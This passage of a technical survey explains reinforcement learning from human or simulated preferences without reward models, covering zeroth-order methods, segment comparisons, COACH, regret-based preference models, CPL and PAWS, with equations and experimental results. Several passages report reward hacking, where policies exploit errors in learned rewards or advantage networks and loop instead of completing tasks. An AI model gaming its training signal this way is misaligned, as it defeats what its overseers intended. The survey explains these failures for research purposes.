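$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right) v.$$

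A single random direction captures only a small part of the true gradient, but the estimates from many directions average to roughly the full gradient. The factor $d$ scales that average to the right length.

Step 4 assumes the Bradley-Terry model. If 35 of 50 people prefer the second trajectory, the log-odds are $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, with a standard error of about 0.31. If all 50 prefer it, the log-odds are infinite, and this one pair would outweigh all the others. ZPG therefore limits the shares before converting them to log-odds. When returns lie between 0 and $H$, they differ by at most $H$, so the limits are $\sigma(-H)$ and $\sigma(H)$.

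This keeps the estimate finite, but it can still be inaccurate. With $H = 20$, a unanimous vote counts as a difference of 20, while 49 votes out of 50 count as 3.9. A trajectory that people prefer 95% of the time has true log-odds of 2.9, yet all 50 voters will prefer it about 8% of the time. The convergence proof therefore requires the number of votes per pair to grow at least with $H^2$.

The perturbation also needs care. In ordinary zeroth-order optimisation $\mu$ can be tiny, but here a finite number of votes biases the log-odds, and dividing by $\mu$ magnifies that bias. With a moderate $\mu$, Zhang and Ying prove that the expected squared length of the gradient falls to the order of

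$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

after $T$ updates. The three terms come from the limited number of updates, of votes per pair and of trajectories. To bring the whole sum down to $\varepsilon$, the total number of votes must grow roughly as $d^8H^3/\varepsilon^5$, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the requirement by 256. Even then, the guarantee covers only a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. A much better policy may exist elsewhere.

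The experiment was correspondingly small. An agent moved for 20 steps on a grid of 25 squares, some with random positive or negative rewards, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy had 100 parameters. Each update used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 votes per pair, all simulated from the known rewards. Average returns were 1.94 for ZPG, 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for DPO with fixed data. The randomness of the moves does not fully explain the last figure, because that version of DPO also had to stay close to a poor starting policy. ZPG's lead over the reward model was small, with a margin of error of 0.09 on each figure, and required a million votes per update.

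### When nobody knows how returns become preferences

ZPG requires a known link function, which turns a difference in return into a probability of preference. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function, but real people's preferences may follow a different one. Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* (2026) removed this requirement. Its algorithm perturbs the policy as before and takes a majority vote on which policy is better. If the perturbed policy wins, the parameters move along $v$, and otherwise they move the opposite way, regardless of the size of the majority.

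This works because a small step along $v$ improves the policy exactly when $v$ points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient. After the vote picks the right sign, every step has a positive component along the gradient. The expected length of the gradient falls to the order of

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the link function at zero, which is larger for judges who are better at separating nearly equal trajectories. The quantity $\varepsilon_D$ is the difference in value below which the votes may favour the wrong policy.

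More votes do not reduce $\varepsilon_D$, as the hospital robot shows. Judges who compare single trips prefer the shortcut 52.6% of the time, so a large enough majority vote will almost always pick it, even though it is the worse route. Zhang and Ying instead have the judge compare batches of $D$ trajectories by their average return. With two trips in each batch, the shortcut wins only 47.5% of the time, so the majority favors the better route. In general, $\varepsilon_D$ shrinks at least as fast as $H/\sqrt{D}$, up to logarithmic factors. However, Zhang and Ying warn that people may not be able to average the quality of many trajectories in their heads.

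They tested the algorithm on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with one pair of runs per update and 101 simulated voters. The voters followed either the logistic function or a linear one, in which the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. Methods that needed a link function always assumed the logistic one. The table gives average final returns over 50 training runs:

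| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the voters changed, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points, while ZPG lost 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. ZPG still did well because the wrong link function mostly distorts the size of each step rather than its direction, so ZPG acts like Sign-SZPO with an uncontrolled step size.

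The reward model's collapse is weaker evidence about reward models in general. All the methods began from a policy trained to imitate an expert, and PPO made that policy worse while the learned reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. But the reward model received only one new pair of runs per update, so it had very little to learn from. The robots also move almost without randomness, so the runs hardly tested the case in which luck misleads a majority.

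### Voting on one action at a time

ZPG and Sign-SZPO use votes to tell which policy is better, but not which actions were good. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) applies the same conversion of votes to single actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, its algorithm runs the policy twice from $s$. One run starts with $a$, and in the other the policy chooses the first action. People vote on which run is better, and the log-odds of the vote, averaged over many such pairs, estimate the advantage, defined as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, without a reward model or a critic.

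Their aim is a policy that is as helpful as possible while staying above a minimum level of harmlessness. Voters therefore compare each pair twice, once for each quality, and the two estimates combine into one advantage:

$$A(s,a) = A_{\text{helpful}}(s,a) + \lambda\, A_{\text{harmless}}(s,a).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy is below the minimum and falls while it is above. The algorithm can't determine which side the policy is on from comparisons alone, because two runs can differ in harmlessness by the same amount whether both are safe or both are dangerous. For the constraint, the voters therefore also have to judge single runs as harmful or harmless.

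Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's average shortfall from the best permitted policy shrinks as

$$T^{-1/2} + L\,\big(M^{-1}\log M\big)^{1/2} + \gamma^H/(1-\gamma),$$

where $L$ bounds how strongly an error in the vote share changes the converted value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the last term is the error from stopping each run after $H$ steps. This is a stronger guarantee than ZPG's because it concerns the best policy overall, but it requires a separate parameter for every combination of state and action.

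It also requires votes on every combination of state and action. In the simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, 64 votes per pair mean at least 2,560 votes per update on each quality. Using 256 votes per pair brought almost no further benefit. The second algorithm avoids comparing every action by perturbing the parameters, as ZPG does. However, it converged more slowly and needed more votes per pair.

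### Comparing short segments

The robot in the hospital can't keep returning to the same doorway to try each movement. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) cuts ordinary runs into segments of $L$ steps and compares the segments. Two segments can come from different runs or from different parts of the same run, and they don't have to start in the same state.

A judge who counted only the reward inside a segment would miss a good deal. A robot that is walking towards the ward and one that is walking away from it may be equally far from it on average. The preference model in SP3O therefore gives each segment $u$ a value that includes where it leads:

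$$G(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L), \qquad P(u^1 \succ u^2) = \sigma\big(G(u^1) - G(u^2)\big).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the judge's estimate, accurate to within $\nu$, of the reward still to come if the current policy continues. Regret-based models instead assume that people know how the best possible policy would behave.

The log-odds of the votes give an estimate $D$ of $G(u^1) - G(u^2)$. (The published pseudocode includes no trimming step, so an implementation has to deal with unanimous votes in some other way.) The loss over $N_p$ pairs is

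$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{n=1}^{N_p}\min\big(D_n w_n,\; D_n \bar w_n\big), \qquad w_n = \prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_k \mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^1_k \mid s^1_k)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_k \mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_k \mid s^2_k)}.$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced the segments, and $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is the policy just before the present gradient step. The factor $w_n$ corrects for the difference between these policies and the policy in training. The algorithm clips every ratio in $\bar w_n$ to stay near 1, as PPO does. At the first step, all the ratios equal 1, and the gradient is $D$ times the direction that makes the first segment's actions more likely. The experiments on simulated robots also used each pair in reverse, with $-D$ as the weight. The result has the same form as P3O, with log-odds from votes in place of a difference between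 reward-model scores.

Why should segments be enough to improve a policy over a whole run? Assmus and colleagues prove that, at this first step,

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\, \nabla_\theta J_{\text{segment}},$$

where $J$ is the expected return of a full run or the expected value of a segment. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 20$, the factor is about 5.5, which only changes the step size. The proof has two parts. Including the future reward at the end of a segment gives every action in it the same value as in the full task. Choosing early segments more often than late ones, in line with the discount, makes the states appear with the right frequencies. The theorem takes the future reward as exact, so it says nothing about a judge's errors.

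Those errors determine how long a segment should be. If the judge can watch $N$ time steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\left(\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,N}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

Long segments leave fewer samples to average over, so the first term grows with $L$. Short segments depend more on the judge's guess about the future, so the second term shrinks with $L$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\nu = 10$ and a million time steps, the bound is 10.2 for single steps, 3.8 for segments of about 300 steps and 6.1 for segments of 1,000. With only 100,000 time steps, the best length falls to about 135. In a test on HalfCheetah with 4,000 training runs per setting, the best length also rose with the number of time steps the judge could see.

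For the main comparison, Assmus and colleagues trained three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. They used 100 random seeds per setting and 50 simulated votes per pair. On Swimmer, reward per time step rose with longer runs for SP3O but fell for online DPO, P3O and ZPG. On HalfCheetah, it held steady for SP3O and P3O and fell for online DPO and ZPG. On Ant, online DPO also improved with longer runs. In the longest runs, SP3O beat every other method on each robot with at least one of the three segment lengths.

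The comparison favours SP3O by giving it more pairs and more votes than P3O. Assmus and colleagues gave each method pairs with the same total number of time steps, except that ZPG got fewer pairs. In runs of 1,000 steps, P3O compared 45 pairs of full runs per update, while SP3O compared 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. At 50 votes per pair, P3O received 2,250 votes per update and SP3O received 112,500. Whether this is fair depends on whether a judge's effort grows with the amount of footage or with the number of decisions.

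For $\hat Q$, the simulated judge used the rewards that the run collected after the segment ended, so a vote on five steps could depend on hundreds of later ones. A person who watches only the segment would have to guess those later rewards.

A second experiment trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Detoxify, a trained classifier that scores single texts, supplied the preferences in place of human judges. SP3O compared sentences, while online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations of a prompt. Because each pair received a single verdict rather than a share of votes, SP3O and P3O set every difference to +1 or −1.

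With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O reached lower toxicity than online DPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and roughly matched P3O. When the continuations grew to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while online DPO and P3O slowed down. The trade-off between toxicity and KL divergence stayed about the same for each method, so the benefit was faster training. Toxicity suits this approach because a reader can often recognise it in a single sentence. A sentence from the middle of a proof or a story would be harder to judge without reading the rest.

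### Comparing what happens from each step onwards

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* assigns credit even more finely. Yu's algorithm starts a group of eight runs from the same state. At a given time step, the judge compares every pair of runs that are still going, considering only what happens from then on. A run's advantage at that step is the average of its results, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The algorithm then updates the policy with PPO.

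Yu proves that the expected update is an ordinary policy gradient, except that the reward still to come is replaced by a win rate multiplied by the chance that at least one opponent is left. The win rate is how often that reward beats those of the other runs still going at the same time. The update therefore depends on how well a run ranks, not on how far ahead it is.

By step 50, however, one robot may be near the ward while another is stuck behind a trolley. The first will probably win whatever it does next. Yu corrects for this with a critic that learns to rank states from the same comparisons. For run $i$ among $n$ runs, the advantage becomes

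$$A_t^i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big[c_t^{ij} - \big(2\sigma(V(s_t^i) - V(s_t^j)) - 1\big)\Big],$$

where $c_t^{ij}$ is the verdict and the rest is the result that the critic predicts from the two states. If the critic puts one robot's state 2 points ahead, the predicted result is +0.76. A win then earns only +0.24, and a loss costs −1.76. The correction doesn't change the expected update, provided the critic has learned only from earlier batches.

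The table gives average final returns over ten training runs per method. All preference verdicts came from the simulator's reward. SPO is an earlier method that compares whole trajectories.

| Task | GRPO with the true reward | Comparisons | Comparisons and critic | Reward model and PPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,622 | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,310 |
| Hopper | 1,914 | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 2,564 |
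| LunarLander | 252 | 262 | 258 | 205 | 102 |
| Acrobot | −129 | −128 | −86 | −208 | −126 |

Replacing the true reward with comparisons made no detectable difference to GRPO's performance, though the runs varied so much that Yu could establish equivalence only on LunarLander. PPO with the true reward and a critic scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice the best result from comparisons without a reward model.

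The reward model learned from the same comparisons, and here it did far better than in the Sign-SZPO experiments. It reproduced at least 99% of the verdicts on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but only about 70% on LunarLander, the one task where it was significantly worse. So a reward model seems a reasonable choice when a sum of single-step rewards can explain the judge's verdicts.

Yu also tried using a learned network for the whole advantage, without the observed verdict. On HalfCheetah, the policy improved quickly for 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, ending at 798. The network's accuracy in comparing states stayed at about 67% throughout, so it didn't reveal that the policy was exploiting errors in how the network ranked actions.

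The critic made a large difference on LunarLander when a quarter of the verdicts were reversed at random. The return fell from 262 to 70 without the critic but stayed at 259 with it. When a similar share of verdicts were wrong but the errors were mainly on near ties, the version without the critic still reached 258.

### Do language-model judges compare better than they score?

Real judges entered Yu's experiments in a test without any training. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, read 2,046 short descriptions of LunarLander runs. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs directly, and ranked whole groups. Yu checked the results against the simulator's reward, counting a tie as half right:

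| Judge | Scoring | Comparing two | Ranking a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring for both judges, partly because the scores bunched together. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and half the pairs it was meant to tell apart were ties. Even without the ties, its scores picked the right description only about 61% of the time, so ties don't explain the whole gap. *Direct Advantage Regression* reported the opposite result when language models evaluated text, so the finding may not carry over to other tasks. Ranking also has a practical benefit, since one call for eight runs yields all 28 comparisons.

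None of these accuracies is high, partly because of how they were measured. The judges often disagreed with the simulator about runs that reached the time limit. In 76% of those runs, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't include this rule.

Yu then trained policies on a language model's rankings. The task, LunarLeft, adds a requirement that the original reward ignores: the lander must finish on the left half of the pad. Flash-Lite ranked the runs every 20 steps. The table compares this with other training signals, and its last column covers only runs that did not crash:

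| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Reward including the requirement, PPO | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Simulated comparisons including the requirement | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Flash-Lite, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Flash-Lite, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs. But an untrained policy almost always crashes, so during training the judge had to pick the less bad of two crashes. The first descriptions it was given left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. Adding these details made learning possible. All five policies learned to finish on the left, which they could not have learned from the original reward. Most still failed to land reliably, and the judge's accuracy on pairs of nearly equal crashes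 remained close to chance, at 53%.

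## Do people's judgments already measure advantage rather than reward?

The algorithms described so far must convert people's judgments into advantages. Older research suggests that people's feedback may already measure advantage, because they judge an action against what they expect of the learner. If so, treating that feedback as a reward would be a mistake. Researchers first developed this idea for feedback from trainers who praise or scold one action at a time, and later extended it to comparisons.

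### Praise that fades

Someone teaching a dog to sit praises the first few successes warmly and later ones hardly at all. The praise resembles an advantage rather than a fixed reward, which would stay the same. The advantage of sitting shrinks because, once the dog sits every time, sitting is no better than its average behavior. A trainer may also praise a mediocre action early on and scold it later, just as the advantage of the technical answer about the blue sky fell from +0.4 to −0.4 when the policy improved.

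MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback this way. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 to +50, with scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side and praise and treats on the positive side.

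The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. The ratings of its first step in that round were:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
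| Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise if the dog had been bad before and blame otherwise, so no fixed reward for that step can explain the ratings. But the ratings don't fully match an advantage either. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet workers who had seen such a dog gave the lowest ratings, though not significantly lower than the group with the good dog. They may have been comparing the detour with the shortest route, which they could see on the map. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but not that people use the learner's average as their reference point.

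### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It puts the trainer's feedback $f_t$ in place of the critic's prediction error, from which algorithms such as PPO estimate the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The person replaces both the reward function and the critic. If the feedback equals the action's advantage on average, this is an ordinary policy gradient and converges to a local optimum. It also converges if the feedback is too harsh or too generous by an amount that depends only on the state, because such a shift acts as a baseline. The low ratings for the repeated detour would therefore do no harm, provided the workers would have judged every other step from that square just as strictly.

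MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. Nobody can react that fast, so the algorithm applied the feedback to the robot's action 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in under two minutes each.

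TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as samples of a fixed function, learned only three of the five behaviours. Praise could also make it unlearn a behaviour. After many rapid rewards for staying still, a single further reward lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled trial, though, because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for.

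Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered how COACH handles three kinds of feedback from trainers: the immediate reward, a 1 for the action they wanted and 0 for any other, and the advantage. They found that original COACH need not reach an optimal policy, because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$. In their example, one route gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives 4 and then 10 a step later. The second route is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH acts as if $\gamma$ were 1.

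Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and credits each piece of feedback to every action taken so far in the episode. With reward feedback, each action's credits add up to the discounted return that followed it. With advantage feedback, the later advantages average to zero, so only the action's own advantage remains in expectation. The expected update is the policy gradient in both cases. With feedback of 1 or 0, a policy collects the most feedback by doing what the trainer wanted every time. They prove convergence for all three kinds of feedback, though a general policy is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum or a saddle point.

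They also state that the original COACH can fail under all three types of feedback. But they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that it should converge under advantage feedback, so the failure is clear only for the other two.

### Comparing segments by regret

Methods that learn from comparisons of robot behaviour usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car is about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost some, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

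Their alternative is that people compare segments by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The measure for a single action is the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where the star means that the best possible policy acts from then on. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. COACH compares an action with the learner's current policy, whereas the optimal advantage compares it with the best policy. The probability of preferring segment $u^1$ to segment $u^2$ is

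$$P(u^1 \succ u^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

This changes the judgments of the hospital robot's routes. The corridor always returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0.8 on average, so choosing the shortcut has a regret of 0.2 whether or not the gate turns out to be open. After watching a lucky trip through the courtyard, a judge who follows the regret model therefore still prefers the corridor 55% of the time, while a judge who looks only at the returns prefers the shortcut 52.6% of the time.

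Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, while comparisons based on reward sometimes do not. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a gamble either loses 10 or wins some prize, with equal probability. A judge who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, and these verdicts can't reveal which it is. (If the judge makes more mistakes on close calls, the error rates do reveal the sizes.)

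To see which model better fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a map. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves had a small cost. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the reward model of preference and 0.57 for the regret model, which means they assigned probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% to what people chose. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed.

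Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the data. With small subsets, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model, but both models always produced it with large subsets.

The regret model predicted people's choices better, but any given move of the van always had the same result, so the study did not test whether people ignore luck. Without luck, the regret of a segment is the value of its starting state minus the sum of the reward collected and the value of its final state. The data are therefore equally consistent with people judging outcomes, as long as they also consider where a segment leads.

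For complete answers to a single prompt, the two models make the same predictions, because both answers start from the same state and nothing follows them. It also doesn't matter whether the reference point is the learner's policy or the best policy. The optimal advantage is the answer's reward minus the highest possible reward for that prompt, and the ordinary advantage is the reward minus the policy's average. The two differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the answer, so they give the same expected gradient. These distinctions do matter for robots, software agents and conversations with several turns.

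### Mistaking optimal advantage for reward

Suppose people compare segments by regret, and a team that doesn't know this fits a reward model in the usual way. The team sums the network's outputs over each segment and fits the sums to the preferences, which is exactly how one would fit optimal advantages. So the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The team should then take the action with the highest advantage in each state, but it instead treats the advantages as rewards and runs reinforcement learning to maximise their sum.

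Using the learned advantages as rewards does no harm if the network has learned the optimal advantage exactly. The best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so the highest possible total is 0, and a policy achieves it only by always taking a best action. These rewards also make learning easier, because the penalty for a mistake arrives immediately. In simulated grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

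Comparisons between segments of equal length don't change if every step's value rises by the same amount. Suppose a step towards the ward should get 0 and a step back −0.5, but the network gives them +0.3 and −0.2. The best action in each state is still to move towards the ward. But a robot that steps forward and back collects +0.1 each time, so it can collect more by repeating this forever than by delivering the medicine. If the values are too low, the policy may end a task that it should continue.

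Knox and colleagues predicted that the mistaken use would favour going on forever when some loop has a positive total, and stopping when every loop has a negative one. They compared the two uses in 1,080 runs. Performance differed in 75 of them, and they correctly predicted which use did better in 73 of those. Adding comparisons that include time after the end of the task, when nothing more happens, moves the highest value in each state closer to 0, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

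Knox and colleagues think this may explain why reward modelling works well despite relying on an inaccurate account of human preferences. However, they used the regret model to simulate all the preferences in their experiments, so the experiments show what happens if that model is right and provide no further evidence that it is.

The paper also applies the idea to chatbots. RLHF usually trains each reply to get a high score on its own, even though the conversation continues. If the score is a reward, this is short-sighted, because a clarifying question may be worth little now but a good deal later. If raters already allow for the rest of the conversation, the score is an optimal advantage, and maximising it one reply at a time is correct. The computation is the same under both interpretations. Which one is right depends on what raters have in mind, and the paper has no data on that.

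### Learning from advantages directly

The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to ask people to compare single actions. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm in which people compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantages. The algorithm fits an advantage function to these comparisons and then takes the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, without learning a reward.

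The paper's bound on the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the largest optimal advantage instead of the largest total reward of a trajectory. The growth is exponential because win probabilities level off at large gaps. If the gap between two trajectories is 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so measuring the gap takes a huge number of them. A single wrong action usually creates a much smaller gap, because the best policy can recover from it. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that the advantage is a linear function of known features.

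Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the advantage function as well. They use a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, with a weight $\alpha$. The optimal policy in this version satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Putting the right-hand side into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

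$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where plus marks the preferred segment and minus the rejected one. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) minimises this loss on stored comparisons, without a reward model, a critic or a policy gradient. DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action and both start in the same state. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so CPL can't raise every action's value by a constant, which was the source of the endless loops.

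Unlike DPO's derivation, CPL's holds in environments where luck affects outcomes, but only because the regret model assumes that judges ignore luck. If the hospital robot's judges compared returns instead, CPL would train the robot to take the wrong route, just as DPO does.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with comparisons generated from an expert policy's estimates of regret. The main alternative, P-IQL, fits a separate network to the comparisons and uses it as a reward. Under the regret model, this is the mistake that Knox and colleagues describe. When the policies received the robot's state as numbers, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and few comparisons per segment, the two did about equally well, but CPL had 2.1 million parameters compared with P-IQL's 9.6 million, and trained in 10.2 hours compared with 16.5.

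Results with real human preferences were mixed across four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 comparisons. CPL was clearly the best method on one dataset (109 against 89 for P-IQL) and clearly the worst on another (48 against 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging regret. Because there were too few comparisons to train CPL directly, they first trained a model to predict people's preferences between whole segments and used it to label more pairs, so these experiments did include a learned evaluator.

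### PAWS keeps an advantage network

*PAWS* (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments), by Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (June 2026), goes back to training a separate network. The network assigns an advantage to each step, and training fits the sums of these advantages over segments to the comparisons. PAWS drops the reward model in name, but it still trains a network on comparisons to score behaviour. This network differs from a reward model in what its scores mean and how the policy uses them.

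The comparisons determine only the total for a segment. Step values of 0 and −4 fit a verdict just as well as −2 and −2, so the individual values are unreliable. PAWS therefore uses only the total. It trains the policy to imitate the stored segments, and every action in segment $u$ gets the weight

$$w(u) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, segments with totals of 0, −1 and −2 get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates training on the best segments. PAWS sets $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of the data effectively counts, which was 10% for the robot arms.

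The table gives average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Both PAWS rows use the same type of network, and the first weights each action by its own estimated advantage.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| PAWS, single-step weights | 44% | 63% |
| PAWS, segment weights | 51.6% | 78.2% |

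The last two rows suggest that most of the gain comes from using whole segments. In Yu's HalfCheetah experiments, credit for each step worked far better than credit for a whole run, but the judge there compared what happened from each step onwards, so each step had its own verdicts. PAWS has one verdict per pair of segments, and the network has to learn how to divide it among the steps. The data also favoured segment weights, because each segment came from one of four policies of different quality, so good actions tended to occur together. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions are mixed at random.

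CPL did worse than P-IQL here, reversing the earlier result. Taranovic and colleagues used far fewer comparisons, and with only 50, CPL did worse than plain imitation. They generated the comparisons from an expert policy's log-probabilities, which in theory equal optimal advantages up to a constant factor. Like most tests of CPL, these experiments assume the regret model without testing it.

In a small test, ten people each compared 50 pairs on two tasks. The two versions of PAWS succeeded at opening a door 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best other method and 56% for CPL. On the button-pressing task, their lead over the best other method was at most two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

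### What if evaluators don't know the best policy?

Regret measures how far behaviour falls short of optimal, so people can judge it accurately only if they know what optimal behaviour is. Suppose someone judging the hospital robot wrongly believes that the courtyard gate is open nine times out of ten. That person would expect the shortcut to return 1.6 on average, and so would see taking the corridor as a mistake. A robot trained on these judgments would learn the judge's false belief about the gate.

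Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret model assumes people can recognise optimal segments, and that this is less realistic when people lack expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would usually be hard to find. The regret model still predicted choices better than the reward model of preference did. This is some evidence that it can predict the choices of imperfect judges, but the workers had just been taught how the task worked and what everything cost.

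People can also judge performances that they couldn't produce themselves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares them to a sports coach, who can give an athlete useful feedback without matching the athlete's skill. This is a good reason to trust a coach about which of two attempts was better, but a weaker reason to think the coach knows how far each attempt fell short of the best possible one.

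Another response is to assume less about the judge. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people compare the reward collected in a segment plus a value for the state in which it ends. SP3O's preference model is similar and uses the future reward under the current policy as that value. If people care only about the reward inside the segment, the value is zero, and a learner that uses this model still recovers what they want. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* also constructs a case in which people choose by reward alone, and a learner that assumes they choose by optimal advantage ends up with goals that conflict with theirs.

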